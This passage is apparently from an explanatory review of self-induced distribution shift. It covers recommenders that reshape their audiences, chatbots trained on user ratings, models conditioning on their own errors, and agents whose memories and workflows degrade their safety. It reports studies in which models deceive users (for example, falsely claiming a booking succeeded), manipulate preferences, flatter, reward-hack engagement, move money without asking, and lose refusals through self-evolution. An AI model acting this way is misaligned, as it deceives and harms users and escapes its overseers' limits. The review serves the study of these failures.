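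Failure was more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually far-sighted learner, and with shorter intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to copy it. Krueger and colleagues tested two suspected causes separately. With an outer loop that summed rewards over a whole interval, agents learned to cooperate only if the interval was longer than one round. This shows that optimising over a longer period can be enough to cause the failure.

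The other suspected cause is the correlation between an agent's present and past moves. To isolate it, the researchers used Q-learning, without an outer loop, to keep a running estimate of the reward from each action. If the agent's previous move were equally likely to be either one, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But an agent usually repeats its previous move. Cooperating after cooperating earns 0 and defecting after defecting earns −1/2, so even a learner that ignores future rewards can rate cooperation about as highly as defection.

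In three of five runs, the Q-learning agents kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. A larger set of 30 runs, which included these five, had ten failures, and much longer runs did not fix the problem. The researchers started each run as if the agent had just cooperated, and gave it one artificial memory of earning −1/2 by defecting. Without this setup, the agents always learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy, context swapping, which regularly moves the learners between copies of the environment. When a learner improves its environment, the benefit goes to the next learner placed there. In population-based training, this helps a competitor and makes the outer loop less likely to copy the learner that made the improvement.

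Swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary learners in both tests, and it stopped Q-learning agents from cooperating most of the time. It was less reliable with ten learners and an outer loop that acted every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

### The simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article to see what revealed incentives might do in a more realistic setting. The recommender, a small neural network, predicts which type of article a visitor will click and puts one type at the top of the page. Readers of the visitor's type then become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them, and their interest in its topic always grows. The recommender therefore changes both who visits, P(x), and what a given type of reader clicks, P(y | x).

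The researchers trained 20 recommenders at a time, each on its own copy of the site, and ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of readers and their interests change faster, and made those interests change more overall. After a few hundred steps, a site typically had only one type of reader left. The copies started with identical readers but ended up with different audiences, even as clicks became easier to predict.

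The outer loop caused more shift than ordinary training only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. Below that level, it caused less. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only relatively strong learners could exploit the opportunity to change their audience. This fits the idea that capability matters, but it's not a clean test, because accuracy also rises as the audience becomes easier to predict.

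On the news site, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift when the outer loop was running, and without the outer loop it mainly made learning harder. Once the copies of the site had different readers, the best recommendations differed too, so swapping a recommender into another copy left it with habits that didn't suit the readers there.

The simulation's rules made readers more interested in whatever they saw, so it can't show how real readers behave. It does show that a change in the training method can make an existing feedback loop run faster and further. The extra shift appeared consistently only when the readers were evenly mixed at the start and the rate set for loyalty was higher than the rate set for interests. The work dates from 2020 and used far simpler learners than today's recommenders and chatbots.

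### When an agent changes the preferences that judge it

Recommenders and chatbots often learn from clicks or ratings, so if they change what people like, they can also change how people judge them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this using reinforcement learning in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They write θ for a person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward for an action depends on θ, and the agent's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

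In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob, who starts out disliking them. The first exposure gives the system a reward of −100 but turns Bob into a believer, and each later exposure gives +100. If the system adds up rewards as Bob feels them at the time, converting him increases the total once it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if a permanent change in preferences lets the system get a higher average reward than it could without the change, planning far enough ahead always creates an incentive to cause it.

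Shortening a recommender's planning horizon removes the incentive for some kinds of harmful influence but, as Carroll and colleagues show, not for all of them. It strengthens the incentive for others, such as clickbait, which gets a click immediately but damages the user's trust later. A recommender that counts only the next click will choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead may avoid it. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

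Judging the system only by a person's original preferences doesn't solve the problem either. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when training began, the system would keep him that way, even if he later had doubts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find flaws in all of them. Some reward unwanted influence, while others are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice. One cautious objective requires every version of the person, before and after any change, to prefer the system's behaviour to having no system. Under that objective, the system could do nothing for Bob, because his preferences before and after the change are completely opposed.

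### Chatbots that learn from approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested these incentives by training a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned harmful behaviour. For example, when a flight booking failed, it claimed the booking had succeeded or talked the user out of the trip. In simulated therapy, it encouraged users who wanted approval for drug use or violence. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful behaviour, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else.

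Most of this is not self-induced shift. The therapy conversations lasted only one turn, so the model was exploiting weaknesses that users already had. The closest case was one in which users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, more users went ahead, and those who did had a good experience and gave better ratings later in the conversation. Here the model did change the users who gave it feedback, although Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setup was unrealistic.

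The safeguards tested were only partly effective. Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

A milder failure occurred in a real product in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed to the sycophancy. Users had seemed to like the new version in trials before the release. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the launch. The episode shows that rewarding user approval can push a chatbot towards flattery, but it doesn't show that the flattery changed what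 users wanted.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for more lasting effects in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting users' beliefs, value judgments or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

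The ratings also depended on whether users noticed the harm. Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs got above-average approval. Approval was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, often because they regretted doing so. Training on such ratings would discourage advice that users come to regret, but it would also reinforce responses that leave them with false beliefs.

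That does not mean that Claude's training encouraged the problem. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts the responses people will favour and can provide the reward in training. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts that invited harmful answers. Choosing the answers the model scored highest did not substantially change the share that were harmful. The evidence from real users is also observational, and comes only from people who chose to leave a rating.

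### What happens to real audiences

Experiments on social media can show more directly whether an algorithm changes its users. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of the platform X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The switch had no detectable effect on which party they supported or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

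Switching the algorithm off had no comparable opposite effect. The researchers think this is partly because the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, which they kept following after it was switched off. Even the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of those who had not.

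People who choose a chronological feed may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure, which might explain some of the asymmetry. The study also does not show that the users became easier to predict, or that the algorithm changed them because doing so improved its score. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the study is evidence of self-induced shift but not of a revealed incentive.

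A recommender can also make a temporary change in behaviour last. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a short campaign for the social good. The campaign changed what people did, and the recommender learned from that behaviour. Users' feeds and engagement stayed different after the campaign ended, leaving the platform unintentionally more engaging.

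Evidence on chatbots is more mixed. In experiments described in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for the next such conversation, but they made this choice immediately afterwards. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that a single session with a chatbot designed to seek a relationship had no detectable effect a month later. Repeated use seemed to matter more, as signs of distress at separation grew over time. The paper warns that such chatbots could create a cycle in which use increases demand.

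### Who benefits from the better fit

Users can limit this influence by using a system less, as *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) shows in a mathematical model. In the model, users who always click end up with an opinion between their original one and the recommended content, while users who gradually click less drift back to their original opinion. Using a system less protects only people who notice the influence and want to resist it, which Bob no longer does once he is a believer.

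When users do not resist, the recommender's performance can improve while it serves them worse. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) measured this with simulated users. A recommender trained without any penalty for changing preferences scored 7.49 when judged by users' final preferences, but −0.08 when judged by their initial ones. One trained with a penalty scored lower by final preferences, at 5.28, but much higher by initial preferences, at 6.21.

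These cases count against the claim that agents become mismatched as they gain influence. A more capable recommender can reduce its mismatch by making its audience fit its habits, much as termites build a nest that suits them. It may even become performatively stable, meaning that its data give it no reason to change. But unlike termites, which live in the nest they build, a recommender can improve its own fit while harming its readers in ways its accuracy score leaves out. On the simulated news site, the score covered only readers who still visited, so driving away nine of the ten types of reader could count as an improvement.

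## Language models that read their own earlier mistakes

A recommender can change its audience in ways that make its predictions more accurate, but a program that learns to drive by copying a human can steer itself into situations it handles badly. Suppose the human always kept to the middle of the lane. A small steering error takes the program's car towards the edge, where the road looks unlike anything in the training data, so another error becomes more likely.

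In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, who studied how robots learn by imitation, proved a limit on how much worse than its teacher a program can do. Suppose the program makes a mistake with probability ε at each step when it sees the views its teacher saw, and loses one point for each bad step. Over T steps, it can lose up to εT² points more than the teacher, because the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can spoil up to T steps.

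For example, a program with an ε of 0.001 that never recovers from its first mistake averages 4.9 bad steps in a 100-step drive and 18.8 in a 200-step drive. Doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the number of bad steps. The bound allows up to 10 and 40, respectively. A program that got back on course at once would average only 0.1 and 0.2.

Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published a remedy in 2011. The program drives, the teacher supplies the right action for each situation the program gets into, and the program trains on those corrections too. If it learns them well, and the teacher could recover from any single mistake with limited extra loss, the program's total extra loss grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, instead of T².

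Language models face a similar problem because much of their training consists of predicting the next word in text that somebody else wrote, but in use they continue text they wrote themselves. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to correct them, an idea borrowed from self-driving cars and robotics. This barely helped, even on simple tasks, because the models' own errors differed from the artificial ones. Sometimes a model detected its error and then repeated it. Wu and colleagues think their results help explain why reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts, has taught self-correction more successfully.

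### A running total

Self-conditioning is a language model's tendency to make more errors when its context, the text it reads before answering, contains its own earlier errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured it with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives one word, adds its number to a running total, and reports the new total.

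Sinha and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families without letting them write out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

Long tasks are hard even at a constant error rate. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. To check whether the error rate itself was growing, the researchers scored each addition separately. If a model has wrongly reported 58 instead of 57 and the next number is −20, an answer of 38 counts as correct, so earlier mistakes don't automatically make later answers wrong. A constant error rate would keep this score level, but the score fell as the task went on.

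Accuracy could have fallen because the growing length of the conversation made the task harder, or because the models were responding to their own mistakes. These normally go together, because a longer conversation contains more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated them by replacing the models' earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and choosing what share were wrong. If accuracy at turn 100 is below its initial level even when every earlier answer is right, the length caused the drop. Any further drop as the share of wrong answers rises, with the length unchanged, is due to the errors.

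Both causes mattered. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even after a perfect history, and it fell steadily as the researchers added errors. Larger models coped much better with length but were still subject to self-conditioning. Three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors rose.

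Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. A model that is good at continuing patterns may continue a pattern of bad arithmetic. Its mistakes change P(x), the distribution of histories it works from, but not P(y | x), because the dictionary still determines the right next total.

The influence of earlier answers also seems harder to locate in larger models. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) put a "Yes" or "No" in a model's previous turn and measured how this shifted the model's answer to a different question. In the three smallest instruction-tuned models, ten attention heads (components that carry information from earlier text) accounted for the whole effect. In models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, the top ten accounted for 28 to 40%.

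Some errors late in a task have another cause. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) counted only steps with no earlier error in the run. On one machine, mistakes on one of the task's rules still rose from 3 in 2,682 steps before step 200 to 5 in 385 afterwards, and a second machine gave similar figures. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, and five errors are very few, but self-conditioning can't explain the rise because there were no earlier errors to copy.

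### Does reasoning first solve the problem?

Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning in Qwen3 models that reason before answering. The models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text in front of them. Another is that the system deleted their reasoning after each turn, so they approached the next turn more independently. The reasoning the researchers inspected did not refer back to earlier answers.

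Ordinary Gemma3 models still self-conditioned when the researchers prompted them to reason step by step and gave them a history of worked solutions. That experiment is harder to interpret because a program wrote the worked solutions and the errors could be in either the lookup or the addition.

Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in one turn. In 2025, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could do no more than six without it. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176 at an accuracy of at least 80%, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the ranking reflects only that period.

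Reasoning models can still do worse when their context contains wrong solutions. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 of these models on problems that came with one or two wrong solutions, and told the models to check those solutions first. On ten problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong solution cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 18%. Stronger models lost much less accuracy. GPT-5 lost 6 percentage points on one set of competition problems but gained 1 on another.

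Labelling the solution as wrong didn't fully remove its influence on the models' later attempts. Cheng and colleagues tested this with a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to make 24. The models' attempts were closer in structure to the wrong solution when they had seen it than when they hadn't, even if the models were told it was incorrect.

These results don't contradict the running-total experiment, because the tasks differ. Each turn of the running total requires a new addition, whereas a model shown a failed solution to the same problem can reuse the whole line of reasoning. Most of the wrong solutions also came from other models, so this part of the study tests sensitivity to errors in general. In a further experiment, however, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own last answer. Its accuracy declined from round to round, while a majority vote among independent attempts improved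 accuracy.

A model's accuracy on a problem when its context contains no errors may also be a poor guide to its accuracy on the same problem after earlier mistakes. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared accuracy on spatial-reasoning problems with and without two earlier wrong answers in the context. Across problems, the correlation between the two was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 for GPT-4.1, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

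### Clearing the history

The simplest remedy is to hide old mistakes from the model. Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in Gemma3-12B's context, and the model's accuracy improved as they shortened this window. This works for a running total because the model needs only the latest total and the next word. It would fail on a task where an instruction from turn 3 still matters at turn 90.

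A summary can keep information that a short context window would drop. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested three models in conversations of 100 turns. With the full dialogue in context, their accuracy was about 60% in turns 1 to 5 and about 10% from turn 21 onwards. Harder questions did not cause the drop, since the models still scored 10 to 14% in those later turns when the difficulty never rose. With a verified summary of the current state instead of the full dialogue, they scored 82 to 86%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing errors and how much from shortening the text. The summary was also verified, whereas a model that summarises its own work could copy a mistake into the summary.

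Asking models to check themselves worked less well. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recalculate the whole sum every turn, Gemma3 models improved at first, but then the recalculations filled their context. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

### How often agents recover

When a model keeps a running total, it gets no sign that anything has gone wrong, but an agent that uses a computer often sees one, such as an error message or the wrong page, and can respond to it. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 records of agents working on desktop and web tasks. Two language models proposed labels for the errors, and three researchers checked every one. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors without help.

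| | Desktop tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,202 | 201 |
| Share recovered | 54.8% | 32.8% |
| Median steps to recover | 2 | 3 |
| Longest recovery | 78 steps | 48 steps |

The two columns differ in more than whether the work was on the desktop or the web. The web agent used GPT-5, while the desktop agents used three other models. The web records also lacked screenshots, so the researchers had less evidence to confirm a recovery. On shared desktop tasks, which allow a more informative comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%.

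After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time, which would be the opposite of self-conditioning. But they didn't compare these agents with agents that had failed to fix the first error, so the difference could simply mean that some types of error are easier to fix.

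Partial recovery did little to help agents complete tasks. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. The ability to recover also seems partly separate from the ability to keep a long task going. Schweim and Ahmad had ten models extend a growing codebase, with one chance to fix each failure, and found that some smaller models recovered well but did not get especially far.

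Some failed runs look like self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that in 20%, 33% and 48% of them, the agent kept repeating or building on an earlier mistake. These estimates are rough because it is often debatable whether a given step was a mistake. They also cover only failures, whereas Duan and colleagues included runs that succeeded.

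### Mistakes that remain in the world

Deleting an error from an agent's history doesn't undo its effects, such as an overwritten file. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens when the history doesn't match the state of the world. They stopped agents at 319 points where an agent had entered a wrong value during a task such as filling in a weekly plan. Another model then took over with the wrong value still in place, but with different versions of the history.

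The new model got 66% of the remaining entries right when given a truthful note that identified the error and gave the correct value, compared with 51% when given a neutral note of the same length. Rewriting the history as though the agent had entered the correct value lowered accuracy from 50% to 44%. Only the note showed that the entry still needed fixing, which may explain why it raised accuracy and the rewrite lowered it. But the two edits also differed in other ways, such as where the correct value appeared and who seemed to have supplied it.

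In a second experiment, the researchers kept the agent's history the same but varied whether the change it had just written was in the database. When the change was missing, a message in the history saying the write had succeeded lowered task success to 28%, compared with 45% for a message reporting failure. When the change was there, the success message raised task success from 38% to 49%.

Pakhomov and colleagues created these disagreements deliberately, but agents also create them on their own. In 393 of 1,074 runs in which an agent declared a task finished, the environment still contained a wrong value that the agent's history recorded as successfully entered.

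Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that restores an agent's history and its files together. When an agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier point to return to and leaves itself a short account of what went wrong. The researchers tested the system with GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks and then removed one part at a time:

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Carry on without rewinding | 62.2% |
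| Full system | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Without restoring the history | 65.9% |
| Without the account of what went wrong | 51.2% |

Restoring the history but not the files did worse than not rewinding at all. Pakhomov and colleagues' results suggest that this happened because the agent's history no longer described its files. Results were also poor without the account of what went wrong, which shows that agents benefit from information about their mistakes, so hiding every trace of failure is a bad general rule. The system can restore only files in the agent's workspace, so it cannot undo other actions, such as sending an email.

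### Feedback that makes behaviour worse

An agent's output can also change the feedback it acts on next. *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026) uses the term "in-context reward hacking" for a loop in which an agent scores better on a stand-in for what its users want while causing more harm. Ordinary reward hacking happens when training rewards the wrong behaviour, whereas this kind comes from repeated feedback while the model is in use and its parameters stay fixed.

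In an experiment that Pan and colleagues published in 2024, GPT-4 wrote tweets and revised them over several rounds to make them more engaging. The tweets became more engaging but also more toxic, even when the model was prompted to avoid toxic tweets. Each revision started from a tweet that the previous round had already made more provocative. The more hostile language improved the agent's score, so someone who tracked only engagement would have seen steady progress.

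Pan found the same pattern in Anthropic's Claude 3 models, and it was worse in the larger ones. In another version, four GPT-4 agents competed for engagement, and both engagement and toxicity rose.

The loop can also make recovery from errors harmful. Pan tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a simulated environment where their tools sometimes returned error messages. Both models found ways around the errors, but they took more unsafe actions as they tried to get around more errors. For example, an agent that can't make a payment because an account is empty might move money from another account without asking. If we only counted recovered errors, this would be a success. All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier and worked in simulations, so the results don't show how strong the effect is in current agents with real audiences and accounts.

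## AI agents that accumulate memory, tools and code

Mistakes in a language model's context usually disappear when the session ends. But many agents now save material between sessions, including notes on past tasks, strategies that worked and small programs to reuse. Earlier tasks therefore help shape the conditions in which each new task starts, even if developers never change the model's parameters.

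Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe the loop roughly like this:

e ∼ π_θ(task, C)

After each task, the agent adds a record of what it did and the result to its memory, and it retrieves material from that larger memory for later tasks. Its behaviour can therefore change with what it retrieves, even while the model's parameters stay fixed.

### Where the agent ends

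If the agent is just the model, its notes are part of its input, so writing a note changes the input distribution P(x) and causes self-induced distribution shift. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) defines the agent more broadly, as the model together with its memory, its tools and its workflow (the sequence of steps it goes through on a task). Under that definition, a new note changes the agent itself.

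Retraining changes the agent on either definition. Paying a refund changes the environment, perhaps including what customers ask for next time. Files and tools are harder to classify as agent or environment because they function as part of both. A saved script adds to what the agent can do, but it is also a file that a person can edit or another agent can run, and it keeps working the same way after developers replace the model.

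Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, found that OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, kept what it learned in six forms. These included log files, new notes, changes to Python code, and a file in which the agent describes its own character, so a developer who checked only the notes would miss the other five.

### Self-training, workflows and stored strategies

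Shao and colleagues use the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that has unintended and harmful results. They tested each of the agent's four parts separately.

To study changes to the model itself, the researchers used methods in which a model trains on tasks it generates. In one method, the model invents coding problems and learns from solving them. Every model trained on self-generated tasks became less safe, even where the training data contained nothing openly harmful. The researchers checked two models every 10 steps over 200 steps of training and found that safety declined gradually. One computer-using agent avoided phishing sites before self-training but clicked on them afterwards. Extra safety training repaired little of the damage, raising one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%.

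An optimiser rearranged the steps in a coding agent's workflow over 20 rounds to improve its score on ordinary programming problems. The best workflow made three separate attempts and combined them. On 160 requests for malicious code, the agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

Shao and colleagues found that the combining step could favour a more detailed and more harmful answer. If the step always preferred an answer to a refusal, the system would refuse only when all three attempts did. If the attempts were independent, that would happen 0.363³ of the time, or 4.8%, which is close to the measured rate. This is only a rough check, because attempts at the same request tend to agree. But it shows how a harmless-looking step could remove most refusals without making the model itself any more willing to help.

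The memory test used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through 50 ordinary software problems for three rounds and drew strategies from them. It was then given the same 160 malicious requests, with the strategies in its context. It refused 87 of them (54.4%), down from 159 (99.4%). The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

It's hard to tell how much of this came from the strategies. Before the change, Shao and colleagues told the agent only that it was a helpful coding assistant, but afterwards they also encouraged it to use lessons from earlier successes to complete the task. They didn't test an equally long prompt with neutral memories, so the encouragement or the length of the text may have weakened the refusals. When they told the agent to treat its memories only as references and to decide independently, the refusal rate recovered to 66.9%, so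 the wording around a memory matters but doesn't explain the whole drop.

### Refunds that earned good ratings

In a second memory test, a customer-service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 simulated requests and stored the rating it got for each. Every ten rounds, Shao and colleagues gave it ten test questions. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. After that, it associated refunds with good ratings and offered them to customers who hadn't asked.

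This is a clear case of self-induced shift, because the agent's own action produced the rating that changed its later behaviour. That also makes its actions hard to predict, in a different way from self-training. Regular tests can show a self-training model becoming less safe, but even ten clean tests of a service agent can't show whether a customer will teach it a bad rule the next day.

This is thin evidence for a general pattern, since it comes from one scenario and ten test questions. The feedback may also have been unusual. The paper's appendix includes a prompt under which the simulated customer who gives the ratings awards high scores only to sales staff who lie about a product. If the service agent's ratings came from a similar prompt, the environment rewarded bad behaviour from the start.

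Most of the evidence on this failure comes from memories that the researchers wrote by hand. They prepared 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with three past successes, three past failures and a new request. An action counted as unsafe if it had scored well before but harmed the user or the business. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro all chose unsafe actions in more than 60% of cases, but never did so without the memories. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a medical assistant, offered reassurance and breathing exercises to someone who had been shot.

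These cases show that models will follow a bad shortcut if their memory makes it look successful, but not how often agents would write such memories themselves. Because the comparison was with no memory, they also don't show what effect six memories of good service would have had.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test on 11 newer models. The table shows the share of unsafe choices for four of them, without memory and then with it. Each area had ten cases, so each case changes the share by 10 percentage points.

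| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% → 90% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 20% |
| Grok 4 | 40% → 70% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 70% | 10% → 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Even without memory, ten of the 11 models made unsafe choices in 40 to 80% of the sales cases, so memory explains only part of the sales results. In customer service, nearly all the unsafe choices occurred when the models had memories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no unsafe choices in any area, so a model can evidently read a misleading record of success without copying it.

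Adding safety instructions to the prompt cut GPT-5.2's unsafe choices in sales from 100% to zero but left them at 100% in customer service. Two other models did slightly worse in sales with the instructions than without them.

### Preferences applied to the wrong task

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) included the comparison with neutral memories that the earlier tests lacked. It studied agents that remember a user's personal preferences and also operate software tools at work. In one example, the agent remembers that the user likes to skim novels. When the user later asks it to merge a large product catalogue, the agent sets the data check to "quick" instead of "comprehensive".

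The benchmark has 105 scenarios in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. Each scenario specifies which tool settings are critical and which values would be harmful. The agent does the task with no memories, with neutral memories, or with memories that express a trait such as impatience or thrift. The neutral memories match the trait memories in length, format and detail. The degradation rate is the share of critical settings for which the agent chooses a worse value than it did with no memories.

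Across eight models, the rate was 0.38 to 0.83 with the preferences and 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories, so most of the effect came from the content of the memories rather than from having extra text in the context.

These rates measure how vulnerable agents are in the worst case, because a language model rewrote each scenario over four attempts to make the drift on GPT-5.2 as large as possible. Ordinary use could produce far less drift. Some of the effect also came from words that the memory and the setting shared, such as a memory about "economy" flights and a setting called "economy". When Dabas and colleagues swapped memories between scenarios so the words no longer matched, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of the effect but GPT-5.4 kept only 41%.

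In this part of the study, a generator wrote the memories, which describe the user, so the agent did not cause the shift. But the drift persisted in a version where three widely used memory systems selected what to save from simulated conversations. There, the agent's own record-keeping helped create the mismatch, because the systems often dropped the context of a preference and stored it as a general instruction. A remark about novels, for example, could be retrieved weeks later as an instruction to be quick.

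Real tools have similar weak points. A scanner flagged 608 of 6,062 public tools as having vulnerable settings. Dabas and colleagues tested samples of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools with GPT-5.2, and induced drift in 42 of the flagged tools but only 3 of the unflagged ones.

### Errors and habits that survive a reset

Deleting a bad rule may not remove its influence. Suppose a household robot found an apple in the fridge and stored the rule "look in the fridge first". It follows the rule on later tasks, so its records fill up with visits to the fridge, some of them successful. Someone then deletes the rule, but the robot reviews its records for lessons and writes the same rule again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction.

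Their evidence for it is suggestive. They flagged a stored rule as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on tasks where it didn't. For each new rule, they then traced which older rules had been in the agent's context when it produced the records the new rule was drawn from. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged than rules without one, by as much as 55 percentage points. But hard tasks could explain this without any inherited error, because a rule that the agent uses mainly on hard tasks will look harmful, and so will later rules drawn from the same tasks.

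*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) reports a similar result. The experiment began with an agent whose written self-description asked for careful answers that admit uncertainty. Tallam changed the description to ask for brief, decisive answers and let the agent collect memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence, then restored the original description but kept the memories. GPT-4.1 scored how brief and decisive the agent's answers were on five risky questions, such as whether to roll out a security patch with incomplete data.

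The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the edit and the new memories, and 5.4 after the description was restored. Although the restored description alone would lead a reader to expect a cautious agent, 68% of the shift remained ((5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68).

The memories might have had this effect even without the edit to the description. Tallam did not test an agent that kept the careful description throughout while serving the same impatient users. The experiment also used only one model, GPT-4.1 mini. In a follow-up with two other models, Tallam measured how far the answers moved from the original ones instead of relying on a model's scores. The answers stayed far from the originals after the description was restored, but they had moved about as far when Tallam changed the description without adding memories. Tallam accepts that this follow-up can't separate lasting effects of memory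 from a general sensitivity to any change in the context.

Agents can pass on attitudes as well as task advice. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* describes an experiment in which models summarised documents, and half of them had adequate work rejected five or six times without a useful explanation. Afterwards these agents expressed slightly less faith in the legitimacy of the system they worked in, a shift of about 2 to 5% on a seven-point scale. In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote notes for future versions of themselves. New agents that read notes by agents who had done repetitive work showed the same shift on average, even though their own work was easy.

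The notes mostly described the working conditions and rarely mentioned politics. The experimenters accept that the agents may have been playing a role, and some agents showed signs of knowing they were in a study. The survey measured what agents said about their work, so it doesn't show whether they worked differently.

### When memory helps

Agents keep memories because the memories often help. Wang and colleagues compared several ways of using memory on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science exercises. Each of three models practiced for ten rounds and then attempted new tasks with its memory frozen. The table shows average success across the nine combinations of model and task type.

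| What the agent keeps | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Rules it has inferred | 49.0% |
| Records of past attempts and inferred rules | 49.3% |
| Records of past attempts | 53.5% |
| Records, with new rules written for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |

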